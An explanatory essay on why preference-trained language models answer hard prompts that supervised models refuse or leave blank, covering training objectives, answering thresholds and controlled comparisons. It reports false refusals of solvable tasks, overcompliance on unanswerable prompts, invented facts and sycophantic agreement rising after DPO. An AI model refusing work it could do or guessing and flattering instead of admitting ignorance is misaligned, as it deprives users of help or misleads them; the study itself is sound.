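# Why preference-tuned language models may answer hard prompts that supervised models refuse or leave blank

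## Supervised training, preference training and the kinds of non-answer

Large language models are programs that continue text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn one into an assistant, developers usually train it first on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then on judgements about which of two answers is better, which is called preference training. Some comparisons have found that on hard or unfamiliar prompts, the supervised model refuses or returns nothing, while the preference-trained model answers. How general this difference is and what causes it are unclear, and answering is not necessarily an improvement.

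Suppose a choir secretary asks three models for a rehearsal plan. She lists six pieces with their lengths and asks for a table that fits them into two hours, with no two Latin pieces in a row and a break before the longest piece. Each row should also name the composer's teacher. One model returns an empty message, another returns an apology and a refusal, and the third returns the full table with a teacher named in each of the six rows.

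Most people would prefer the table, at least until they check it. It may put two Latin pieces next to each other, and the teacher in row four may be invented and end up in the printed programme. The apology would have taken up only a minute of the secretary's time. Nobody can tell from the table alone whether the model is better at this sort of request or only less likely to return a non-answer.

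### The order of training

Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This stage rewards likely continuations and does not produce anything like an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows what the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B wrote after the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which starts from the same pretrained model and adds the later training stages, stopped after two sentences.

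SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but only on prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to reproduce each response token by token, including refusals, which these datasets often contain. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) published a complete open recipe, in which about 12% of the 939,000 prompts in the supervised mix came from safety and noncompliance datasets. The same datasets supplied about 15% of the prompts for the preference stage, so both stages included training on when to decline.

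Preference training uses comparisons between whole responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarises the older version, in which the supervised model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any response. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model, partly because the reward model's scores are only accurate for text similar to its training data. The paper's own method, DPO (direct preference optimization), needs no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred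 response relative to the rejected one.

In these comparisons, a refusal is one more response to be judged. Preference training makes refusals more or less common depending on which responses they are compared with and who judges them. SFT shows the model only responses to copy, while preference training, as Lambert points out, also shows it what to avoid.

Many recent models go through a further stage called verified-answer training, in which a program checks each answer, such as the result of a maths problem, and only correct answers receive a reward. Under the plain version of this rule in Tülu 3, an honest "I don't know" and a wrong number both receive no reward. Unlike preference training, this stage does not use anyone's preferences, though both often use reinforcement learning.

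Preference training usually follows SFT, a pattern OpenAI's InstructGPT set in 2022, but the order can vary. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) train their main reasoning model with SFT, then DPO, then verified rewards, and report gains at each step. They also release a variant that goes straight from pretraining to verified rewards. In the usual order, a "preference-trained model" is the supervised model with more training. Two assistants from different companies differ in far more than that one stage. The releases of Lambert and colleagues are especially useful for this question because they include the weights after SFT, after DPO and after verified-answer training, so outsiders can give the same prompt to all three models.

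### Kinds of non-answer

The most general definition comes from a survey. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as the refusal to answer a query, and treat it as a matter of degree. On their scale a response scores 1 if the model abstains fully, 0 if it simply answers, and something between for a mixture such as "I can't answer that, but I suppose it might be...". They give three grounds for abstaining:

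- the query has no answer, or lacks the information that an answer needs;
- the model is not confident enough in its response;
- the query or the response conflicts with human values, such as safety or privacy.

Complete failure of any one of these is enough for full abstention. Wen and colleagues class responses that ignore the question or replace it with another as failures to follow instructions, and so don't count them as abstention.

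This definition is too wide for a question about what models know, because its last ground includes refusals by models that could answer. A model that declines to explain how to pick a lock, for example, may be able to explain it very well. It is clearer to reserve "abstention" for a deliberate non-answer that a model gives because it lacks the knowledge or the prompt lacks the information, and to use "non-answer" for any response that doesn't attempt the task. At least five kinds of response then count as non-answers, and a sixth is a borderline case.

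The blank is the most mechanical kind of non-answer. Models mark the end of a response with a special token, and if that token comes first, the user sees nothing. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) points out that SFT treats the end token like any other and that each example contains it only once, at the very end. The paper was concerned with models that run on too long, but treating the token this way could also let them stop too early. In *TRL*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, a user reported that a small fine-tuned model returned nothing in almost 30% of cases. Removing the past conversation from the training data brought that below 10%. This is one person's anecdote, but it suggests that the blanks came from the layout of the data rather than from doubt about the answers. Some blanks come from outside the model. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't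 Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, a safety filter returned an error in place of a reply 2% of the time.

Policy refusals concern what the model is permitted to do, but their wording often gives no reason. Li and colleagues sorted the refusals in their sample by stated rationale: 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% claimed inability. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. All of those prompts were harmful, so the grounds were easy to guess. If the choir secretary receives the same unexplained refusal, it could be a safety refusal triggered by mistake or a sign that the task is beyond the model. Li and colleagues also classify responses by what they deliver, since some state a refusal but then comply, and others do the opposite.

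Abstention in the narrow sense includes admitting ignorance ("I don't know who taught this composer") and asking a clarifying question when the prompt lacks necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give the dog. The model should ask what the dog weighs.

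Hedged answers are hard to classify as attempts or abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats, expressions of uncertainty and partial answers as abstention. But "probably around 100 mg, though do check with your vet" contains a dose, and someone may give it. It makes more sense to call a response an attempt if it commits to something that can turn out wrong. A model that hedges a lot will look more cautious under Kirichenko and colleagues' rule than under this one.

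Last, there is irrelevant text, such as the plant breeders' rights above. It has nothing to do with caution.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues sort responses into correct, incorrect and "avoidant". The avoidant category covers nearly all kinds of non-answer, including stray continuations, hedging, and refusals on grounds of ignorance or ethics. This is reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted to know how often a user ends up with a plausible wrong answer, but it doesn't help explain why non-answers disappear. Suppose a supervised model leaves 20 of 100 prompts blank and admits ignorance on 10, and after preference training only the 10 admissions remain. Non-answers have fallen by two thirds, although the model is as ready to admit ignorance as before.

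### What makes a prompt hard

The choir prompt is hard in more than one way. The model may not know the name of an obscure composer's teacher, because the name was never in the training text or the model didn't learn it, and reasoning can't recover it. The timetable is complex but solvable, since the prompt contains all the information needed. If the secretary had forgotten to give the lengths, the timetable would be unanswerable as posed for any model or person.

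The right response differs each time. The model should admit that it doesn't know the teacher, work out the timetable, and ask for the missing lengths. Refusing to work out a timetable it could have gotten right is a false refusal. Averaging over all "hard" prompts therefore mixes cases where more answering is good with cases where it is bad.

In their benchmark, Kirichenko and colleagues further divide unanswerable questions into those that have no agreed answer, have a false premise, are out of date, depend on personal opinion, or lack either context or a clear intent. They made some test items by deleting the text before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems, which makes the problems impossible to solve but leaves their style intact.

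Zhou and colleagues instead grade difficulty by what people expect to find hard. For sums, they count the carrying operations, and for questions about cities, they use how little known the city is. Harder sums are therefore more complex, while harder city questions mostly require more obscure knowledge. A model might reasonably keep answering the sums but stop answering the city questions as they get harder, so difficulty is not a single quantity even within one careful study.

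An "out-of-distribution" prompt is unlike those in some stage of training, so the term is only clear when the stage and the kind of difference are specified. The choir prompt may be ordinary by the standards of pretraining, which covers plenty of concert programmes, and still resemble nothing in the supervised examples. Being out-of-distribution is also different from being hard. A simple sum can be out-of-distribution if it is in a language that the SFT data lacked, while a hard maths prompt can be well within the distribution of the Tülu 3 supervised mix, which has about 150,000 synthetic problems aimed at advanced mathematics. Researchers also apply the term to responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) uses it for responses missing from the preference data, and shows in a toy setting with eight prompts and eight responses that DPO can raise the probability of such a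 response, in one instance from 0.11 to 0.23. This finding is about unfamiliar responses, so it doesn't establish that DPO makes models more willing to answer unfamiliar prompts.

### Four explanations

According to the calibration explanation, a preference-trained model may answer where its supervised parent did not because it has become better at estimating whether its answers would be right. This involves two properties. Calibration in the strict sense is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the model's choice to answer separates the prompts it would get right from those it would get wrong. A model that gives 60% confidence to everything and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence provides no basis for choosing which prompts to answer. In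 the choir case, a model that had improved in this way would name the five teachers it has right and leave the sixth blank with a note, whereas its parent declined all six.

Another possibility is a change in willingness. The model would have a lower answering threshold, which is the chance of being right above which it answers, but the same discrimination. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on 50 questions and a 30% chance on another 50. With a threshold of 50%, it answers only the first 50 and gets about 45 right and 5 wrong. With a threshold of 20%, it answers all 100 and gets about 60 right and 40 wrong, so it gives more correct answers even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

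A model's threshold for answering can move very easily. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that small models, when told to refuse if the supplied text was insufficient, often refused even when the text contained the answer. Without that instruction, they almost always answered when given the right text, but they also answered 79% of the time when given the wrong text. Only the prompt changed, not the training, but the result shows that much of a refusal rate can be unrelated to ability.

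Overcompliance means answering as asked when the right response is to decline, ask for information or correct a false premise, as when the dog's owner is given a number of milligrams. It differs from willingness because the question as posed has no right answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds internal signs in reasoning models of whether a problem is solvable, yet the models answer the unsolvable ones anyway, so overcompliance need not come from a failure to detect the problem. A related habit seems to grow with preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate at which Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agrees with users more than doubled after DPO. This evidence is suggestive at most, because agreeing with a user is not quite the same fault as inventing a dose, and the rate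 also depended on how the developers had chosen the preference pairs.

The remaining explanation is greater competence, which can look like any of the others. Competence here is the share of prompts a model gets right when it must answer all of them. If training makes the model better at timetables, it will answer more timetable prompts and be right more often, even if its threshold and self-knowledge stay the same. Scores from Lambert and colleagues make this plausible. Between the SFT and DPO versions of their 8B model, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 31.5 to 42.0, while accuracy on PopQA, a test of recalling facts, stayed at 29.3. Preference training appears to have helped with solvable problems without adding knowledge. However, benchmarks normally mark missing or misformatted answers as wrong, so some of the gain in mathematics may come from answering in the expected form.

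The four can operate together, and probably do. But they presuppose that supervised models decline more often, which is not always true. The best support for this pattern in the survey by Wen and colleagues is a pair of studies in which SFT made models too conservative and DPO then helped, but the discussion there is about SFT on data designed to teach abstention, which is a special case. The survey also covers work in which fine-tuning on facts absent from pretraining made models hallucinate more, so supervised models can answer when they shouldn't. Wen and colleagues also warn that preference training can produce too much abstention if the reward model overweights safety or the preference data favour refusals.

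Broad comparisons don't settle whether preference training makes models answer more often. Zhou and colleagues found that early models more often avoided questions, while later models, adjusted to follow instructions, more often gave wrong answers instead. However, their adjusted group includes the BLOOMz models, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the Tülu 3 checkpoints with the pretrained model and found that the later stages mostly raised the rate of correct abstention, except on questions with missing context. Verified-answer training was the stage that lowered the rate.

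## What the training objectives predict

SFT and preference training optimise different quantities, and their formulas have fairly definite consequences for non-answers. Depending on the example responses and the rewards, preference training should turn refusals into answers in some cases and guesses into admissions of ignorance in others.

### Copied refusals and default responses

Take a prompt x and an example response made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, where yₙ is the end token. For this example, SFT minimises

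L = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after everything before it. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the examples. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the responses in the data, whatever they contain. No term in it measures truth or usefulness, so a refusal is as good a target as an answer.

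Suppose a model can't distinguish between the prompts in a group, and a share q of their example responses are refusals. If the model refuses with probability s, the average loss from that choice is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), which is smallest at s = q. The model therefore learns to refuse at the rate in that group's examples, which can be far from the rate in the whole dataset. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are about things the pretrained model has no information about. If 60 of those 100 responses are refusals, and 20 of the other 900 are, then refusals make up only 8% of the data. But a model that can detect only that a new prompt belongs to the first group will refuse it 60% of the time.

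Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a general version of this idea in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Fine-tuning can build on links between questions and answers that the pretrained model already has. For examples without such a link, the easiest way to reduce the loss is a single blind guess that fits all of them as well as possible. In SFT, that guess is the mix of responses attached to the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on the same guess when it is later given an unfamiliar question.

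Their clearest test used multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and the pretrained model Llama 2 7B. One model was trained on target answers split evenly among A, B, C and D. For a second model, the targets for familiar questions still included all four letters, but those for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's moved towards half B and half C. An unfamiliar question is no more likely to have B or C as its correct answer, so the second model must have learned this default from its training targets.

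The same team then worked with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. They made three training sets:

- every question had its true answer;
- familiar questions had the true answer, and unfamiliar ones had "I don't know";
- the same number of "I don't know" labels fell on questions regardless of familiarity.

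On unfamiliar test questions, the first model mostly gave wrong answers and the second increasingly said "I don't know". The third said it at about the same rate whether or not the question was familiar. So a supervised model can refuse often without distinguishing familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, if its training examples pair refusals with the wrong questions.

The test questions in these experiments were unfamiliar relative to pretraining, but they came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions and looked just like them. The choir secretary's timetable is the opposite case, because it is unfamiliar only relative to the supervised examples. Kang and colleagues remark that models tend to produce nonsense on prompts outside the fine-tuning distribution, but they did not study such prompts. A supervised model may fall back on a refusal there, but this is an inference that none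 of these experiments tests. It seems plausible if most of the odd-looking prompts in the SFT data came with refusals, which might happen if safety datasets supply many of the contrived ones.

### Where blanks could come from

Some blank answers may be copied from the training data. Alpaca, an early and widely used SFT dataset, consists of 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) lists empty outputs among the dataset's known defects, and *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) mentions empty outputs, empty code examples and outputs reading "N/A" among the faults that a cleaned version fixes. By the argument above, a model trained on the original should reproduce these faults about as often as they occur in the data, and more often on prompts similar to those with faulty outputs.

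Models can also assign high probability to blank outputs even when their training data contain none. The first evidence came from machine translation models, which use the same token-by-token loss. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search procedure guaranteed to find a translation model's single most probable output. They ran it on 2,169 sentences for English-to-German translation. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, it was nearly always empty.

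Nobody had noticed this in ordinary use because standard decoding methods don't search for the most probable complete output. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, and beam search keeps a handful of promising partial translations. Neither returned any blanks on the same sentences. A blank scores highest only when complete outputs are compared, because the probability of a long sentence is the product of many numbers below one, while the probability of a blank is that of a single token.

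*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) identifies two causes of this preference in models whose training data had no empty translations. One is label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to be somewhat less than fully confident in each correct token. This lowers a translation's log-probability a little at every token, and the reductions add up over a long translation. With typical numbers from their German-to-English model, a 20-word translation has a log-probability of about −8.0 without smoothing, compared with −8.9 for an empty one. With smoothing, the 20-word translation falls to about −10.2 and the empty one to −9.4, so the empty translation becomes more probable.

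The other cause is that every example ends with the same end token. The model has a single internal representation of this token, so learning to produce it after sentences of many different lengths also raises its probability at other positions, including the first. When Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end token, the share of blanks in a very wide beam search fell from 52.5% to 2.5% for German to English. For English to German, they kept only training pairs with the most common lengths, enough to cover half the distribution, and blanks fell from 42.5% to 1%. Responses in chat data vary in length far more than translations do, which suggests the same effect could occur in chat models, though these experiments didn't test them.

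*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a different explanation, in which even a perfectly trained model can rank a blank response highest. Suppose one training example in 1,000 has a blank response by accident, and a request has 10,000 equally good answers. A perfectly trained model gives the blank a probability of 0.001 and each good answer about 0.0001. The blank is then ten times as probable as any single answer, although a user who samples from the model sees it only about once in 1,000 tries. Less contamination is needed when there are more good answers. In the paper's example of a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ possible wordings, ten bad outputs mixed in at a rate of one in a trillion would be more than enough. Contamination can't explain the results of Shi and colleagues, whose data contained no blanks, so both explanations are probably needed.

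The same group ran the exact search on three language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. Yoshida reports the fuller figures in the thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024):

| Model | Prompts where a blank is the most probable response | Average probability of a blank |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (pretrained only) | 70.7% | 0.00011 |
| Alpaca (LLaMA after SFT on the Alpaca data) | 16.0% | 0.000018 |
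| Guanaco (LLaMA after SFT on conversations) | 7.7% | 0.0000025 |

SFT therefore reduced blanks on both measures. The thesis attributes this to fine-tuning data that always contain a full response, which isn't quite right for Alpaca, since others found empty outputs in it. Alpaca also contains the placeholder "nooutput" in 28 of its 52,000 examples (about 0.05%), yet this was the most probable response to 46 of the 1,000 test prompts (4.6%). The model learned this non-answer directly from its supervised data, and it was the most probable response because its wording never varies.

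The prompts that led to blanks were not especially hard. When Alpaca was asked for a short paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, its most probable response was a blank. When it was asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, its most probable response was the first 151 tokens of the preamble. The difference depends on how many different responses share the probability. A hard prompt could also lead to a blank if the model spreads its probability over many possible answers, but Yoshida and colleagues compared open-ended with closed requests, not hard with easy ones.

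The evidence on chat models covers only the most probable responses of two small models from 2023, and users rarely see those responses. At the average probability Alpaca gives a blank response, a user sampling responses would get about one blank in 55,000. Empty modes therefore can't explain a supervised model that returns nothing on a noticeable share of prompts. For that, the end token must have a large probability at the first position. The forum user whose small model left almost 30% of responses blank was decoding greedily, as the code in *TRL* shows, so in those cases the end token was the most likely first token. The thread doesn't establish why. It is also only an inference that unfamiliar prompts make chat models end early or that preference training prevents this. None of the work on empty modes compared a supervised model with its preference-trained successor.

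The argument about wording also applies to refusals, and it affects how they are tested. Suppose a supervised model refuses 20% of the time, always in the same sentence, and spreads the other 80% over thousands of different answers. Its most probable response is a refusal, but under sampling it refuses only one time in five. Under greedy decoding, whether it refuses depends on whether the refusal's first word is more probable than the most likely first word of an answer. Two evaluators using different decoding methods could therefore report very different refusal rates for the same weights.

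### How preferences change the odds

Preference training with a reward model looks for the probabilities that maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the supervised model)

The divergence, known as KL divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

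Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

Z(x) cancels out when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so preference tuning multiplies the supervised model's odds between them by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. Suppose the supervised model from before answers with probability 0.4 and refuses with probability 0.6, and every answer has a reward 1 higher than a refusal. With β = 0.5, the odds of answering rise from 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 to 0.67 × exp(1/0.5) = 4.93, a probability of about 0.83. If a refusal had the higher reward by 1 instead, the probability of answering would fall from 0.4 to about 0.08.

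A reward gap of 1 is a modest preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning pairwise choices into rewards, it means that raters pick the answer over the refusal 73% of the time. Raters can therefore choose the refusal in 27% of comparisons and still produce a model that refuses only 17% of the time. The penalty weight β matters as much as the raters' preference. At β = 2, the same preference raises the probability of answering to only 52%, while at β = 0.1 it nearly eliminates refusals.

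The formula multiplies the supervised model's probabilities, so it can only amplify what that model already does. If the supervised model answers a prompt one time in 1,000, the gap in the example raises that rate to about seven in 1,000. A large increase in how often hard prompts are answered therefore implies either a large gap relative to β or a supervised model that already answered some of the time.

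Whether the extra answers show better judgement depends on how the gap in reward between answering and refusing varies from prompt to prompt. The table below takes three kinds of prompt, on which the supervised model would be right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time if it answered. In the third column, the gap is +1 for all three kinds. In the fourth, it is +1, 0 and −1 respectively. The table uses β = 0.5.

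| Chance of being right | Supervised model answers | After an equal gap | After a gap that tracks correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 40% | 83% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 1% |

If the gap is equal for all prompts, training multiplies the odds of answering by the same factor for each. The prompts stay in the same order, from most to least likely to get an answer, so discrimination doesn't change. But the answering threshold falls. Before training, the model was more likely than not to answer only the first kind of prompt, and afterwards this is true of the first two. This is a change in willingness alone. A gap that tracks correctness instead improves discrimination, because it widens the differences between prompts in the odds of answering.

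If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, the supervised model answers 31 of 100 prompts correctly and 12 incorrectly. Tuning with the equal gap changes this to 44 right and 31 wrong, and tuning with the tracking gap changes it to 36 right and 10 wrong. The model tuned with the equal gap therefore scores higher on any benchmark that counts only right answers.

All this describes an ideal solution, which actual training only approximates. The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't determine what happens on prompts unlike any in the preference data. On those prompts, the gap depends on how the reward model, or with DPO the language model itself, extrapolates.

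### Deriving the threshold

If true answers earn a higher reward than false ones, the ideal solution moves probability from false answers to true ones on every prompt, even when the model can't distinguish them. This is also unrealistic. If a real network hasn't learned who taught the composer in row four, training can only change whether it offers a name.

Let p be the chance that its answer is right, and let U stand for the average reward of each outcome. Answering earns p × U(correct) + (1 − p) × U(wrong) on average, and refusing earns U(refuse). Answering pays when the first is larger, which happens when

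p > (U(refuse) − U(wrong)) / (U(correct) − U(wrong))

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, the threshold is 1/2. The expected reward for answering exceeds that for refusing by 2p − 1, which is positive on prompts the model probably gets right and negative on the others, much as in the last column of the table. Because training also penalizes moving away from the supervised model, the threshold marks where training switches from encouraging refusal to encouraging an answer. A model that began by refusing nearly everything may still refuse many prompts above the threshold.

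The threshold falls if raters mistake some wrong answers for correct ones. If they do so for a quarter of wrong answers, the average reward of a wrong answer is 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 1 = −1/2, and the threshold falls to (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. If they miss half of the errors, the average reward of a wrong answer is 0, the same as for a refusal, so the threshold is 0 and the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. If they miss more than half, answering has a higher average reward than refusing even when the prompt has no right answer, as with the dog whose weight the owner left out. Willingness to guess then becomes overcompliance because raters detect fewer errors, even though their preferences are the same. How many errors raters miss is an empirical question, but they probably miss more on hard prompts than on easy ones. If so, the threshold is lowest on the prompts that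 the model most often gets wrong.

Raters can also err the other way. If they reject a quarter of correct answers but catch every wrong one, the threshold rises to 2/3. The threshold also depends on how raters score refusals. With the other rewards as before, it is 1/4 if a refusal earns −1/2, and 3/4 if raters value candour enough to give a refusal +1/2. A blank presumably earns less than a polite admission of ignorance. If it earns as little as a wrong answer, any attempt is at least as good as a blank, and preference training should remove blanks well before it reduces admissions of ignorance.

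These calculations assume that the reward is an average over many ratings. A reward model fitted to pairwise choices won't average in exactly this way, so the fractions are only illustrative, but the direction of each effect should hold. These effects don't arise in SFT because its loss contains no rewards. How readily a supervised model answers depends only on how its training examples were distributed over the prompts it can tell apart.

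### The argument that supervised models should guess more

A well-known argument leads to the opposite expectation. It is associated with John Schulman, who gave a 2023 talk on the progress and challenges of training from human feedback, and with Yoav Goldberg. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) began by asking why reinforcement learning should be any better than learning from demonstrations.

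For questions of fact, the argument starts with an example answer that correctly names a composer's teacher. If the model learned the name in pretraining, SFT teaches it to give that name. If it didn't, the loss still falls when the model puts probability on a name it has no grounds for, so it learns to produce plausible names. An example answer of "I don't know" would teach a model that had learned the name not to give it. The right target therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining, which the person writing the examples can't see. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded according to whether they are true. Guesses lose reward on average and learned facts gain it, so the model can learn to answer only when something in its internal state distinguishes a learned fact from a guess.

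On this view, supervised models guess and models trained further by reinforcement learning abstain, which is the reverse of the pattern in question. The argument holds only under certain conditions. The example answers must be mostly facts, including some the model doesn't know. The reward must distinguish true answers from false ones, and it must be lower for a false answer than for an abstention. The model must also abstain some of the time before reinforcement learning starts, because otherwise there are almost no abstentions to reinforce.

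Kang and colleagues tested the condition on rewards directly. They used PPO to train models on the same trivia and multiple-choice questions under two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0. By the formula above, the thresholds are 0 and 0.6, respectively. On familiar questions, both models tended to answer correctly. As the questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly guessed at random, while the second increasingly abstained. Reinforcement learning produced both behaviors, and only the reward for abstaining differed. However, the rewards came from known correct answers rather than from anyone's judgment of the responses, so the experiment does not test preference training.

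The supervised experiment by Kang and colleagues also qualifies the other half of the argument. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions learned to abstain selectively from imitation alone. The researchers could write those targets because they had first sampled 12 answers per question to find out what the pretrained model knew. This is easy for trivia. For a biography or the choir programme, someone would have to write a response that keeps the parts the model knows and leaves out the rest, and Kang and colleagues note that collecting such responses can be expensive.

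They therefore used reinforcement learning for longer texts, with a reward model in place of the known answers, but reward models also have default responses. A reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all true rated unfamiliar statements as true, and one whose unfamiliar examples were all false rated them as false. Answers from a stronger system contain many accurate details that a reward model can't verify, so a reward model trained on them can learn to rate unverifiable detail highly.

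To see how much this matters, the team trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and to summarise the plots of films and books. An automatic checker supplied the labels for the reward models, with +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. One reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5. The other, which they call conservative, learned from texts by Llama 2 7B itself, whose statements on unfamiliar subjects were mostly false. The first vastly overrated texts on unfamiliar subjects and the second did not. The share of true facts came out like this:

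| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then PPO with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then PPO with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet programme, the supervised model made up a small yellow dog and its owner, a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward gave a vaguer reply that mentioned puppets. Schulman and Goldberg's argument predicts this behaviour, which appeared to some degree even with the reward model that overrated unfamiliar texts. There is less reason to expect it from ordinary preference training, because the labels here came from a fact checker that penalised every false statement. Kang and colleagues also caution that they fine-tuned their models for single applications.

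Which prediction holds therefore depends on the responses that the supervised data pair with unfamiliar prompts and on how the later reward scores a wrong answer relative to a non-answer. If those responses are refusals and the raters are lenient or easily fooled, the supervised model should decline and its successor should answer. The reverse should happen if the supervised data are full of facts the model had not learned and the reward penalizes errors more than non-answers. If the data are full of such facts but the raters are lenient, both models should guess, and their refusal rates should hardly differ.

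## Controlled comparisons of supervised and preference training

A controlled comparison of supervised and preference training starts from one model, trains it in two ways for the same purpose, and gives both versions the same test prompts. The researchers choose which prompts have a refusal as the training target and which responses count as better, and the predictions above depend on these choices. In most such experiments, the supervised version refuses more, but it is harder to tell whether the preference-trained version is better at answering only when it should.

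### Training a model on its own ignorance

The most direct test is in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024). Cheng, Sun and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7b-chat decline the questions it couldn't answer and answer the rest. This small assistant had already been trained by its developer and almost never responded that it didn't know an answer.

To label each TriviaQA question as "known" or "unknown" to the model, the team sampled ten of the model's answers to it. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, a check that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time. If all ten answers were correct, the question was labeled "known", and the training target was one of those answers. Otherwise it was labeled "unknown", and the target was a fixed sentence saying that the model did not know the answer. Under this rule, 45% of the 11,313 test questions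 were "known".

The rule is so strict that a question the model answers correctly nine times out of ten is labelled unknown, and refusing it counts as correct.

For SFT, the team trained on the whole labelled set. For preference training, they first ran SFT on half of it, then had that model write several responses to each question in the other half. They built the pairs from these responses:

- for a known question, a correct answer is preferred to the refusal;
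- for an unknown question, the refusal is preferred to a wrong answer that the model had written.

DPO trained the model directly on these pairs and added a small supervised term. PPO used a reward model trained on pairs built in the same way. Best-of-ten used the half-trained model without further training. The model wrote ten responses to each test question, and the reward model picked one.

Each test response is a correct answer, a correct refusal (of a question labelled unknown), a false refusal (of a question labelled known) or a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues count the first two together as "truthful". Besides TriviaQA, they used Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries not used in any of the training, and ALCUNA, which asks about invented entities made by altering the attributes of real ones.

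| Training | TriviaQA: correct answers | TriviaQA: correct refusals | TriviaQA: truthful | Natural Questions: correct answers | Natural Questions: correct refusals | Natural Questions: truthful | Invented entities: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 15.93% | 53.99% | 69.92% | 98.01% |
| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 20.91% | 45.60% | 66.51% | 98.08% |
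| PPO | 35.90% | 40.57% | 76.47% | 23.13% | 42.08% | 65.21% | 92.66% |
| Best-of-ten | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 20.55% | 47.40% | 67.95% | 98.32% |

On both question sets, every preference-based method answers more questions correctly than SFT but correctly refuses fewer. On TriviaQA, DPO gains 10.7 points of correct answers and loses 7.6 points of correct refusals, a ratio of about 0.7 correct refusals lost per extra correct answer. On Natural Questions, it gains 5.0 points and loses 8.4, a ratio of about 1.7. PPO's ratios are similar, at 0.8 and 1.7. A user who minds wrong answers no more than needless refusals would therefore do better with DPO on TriviaQA and SFT on Natural Questions.

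The net loss on Natural Questions seems to come mostly from its difficulty, rather than from preference training failing on unfamiliar questions. The model knows the answers to 45% of the TriviaQA questions but only 25% of those in Natural Questions, so becoming more willing to answer gives it many more chances to go wrong on the second set. On TriviaQA, the correct refusals lost amount to 14% of the unknown questions, and the correct answers gained amount to 24% of the known ones. The figures for Natural Questions are 11% and 20%. With TriviaQA's mix of known and unknown questions, those smaller changes would again mean about 0.7 correct refusals lost for each correct answer gained. This estimate is rough, because some of the extra correct answers are to questions labelled unknown. If difficulty is the main cause, the same training would probably do just as badly on a harder selection from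 TriviaQA.

### Better judgement or more willingness

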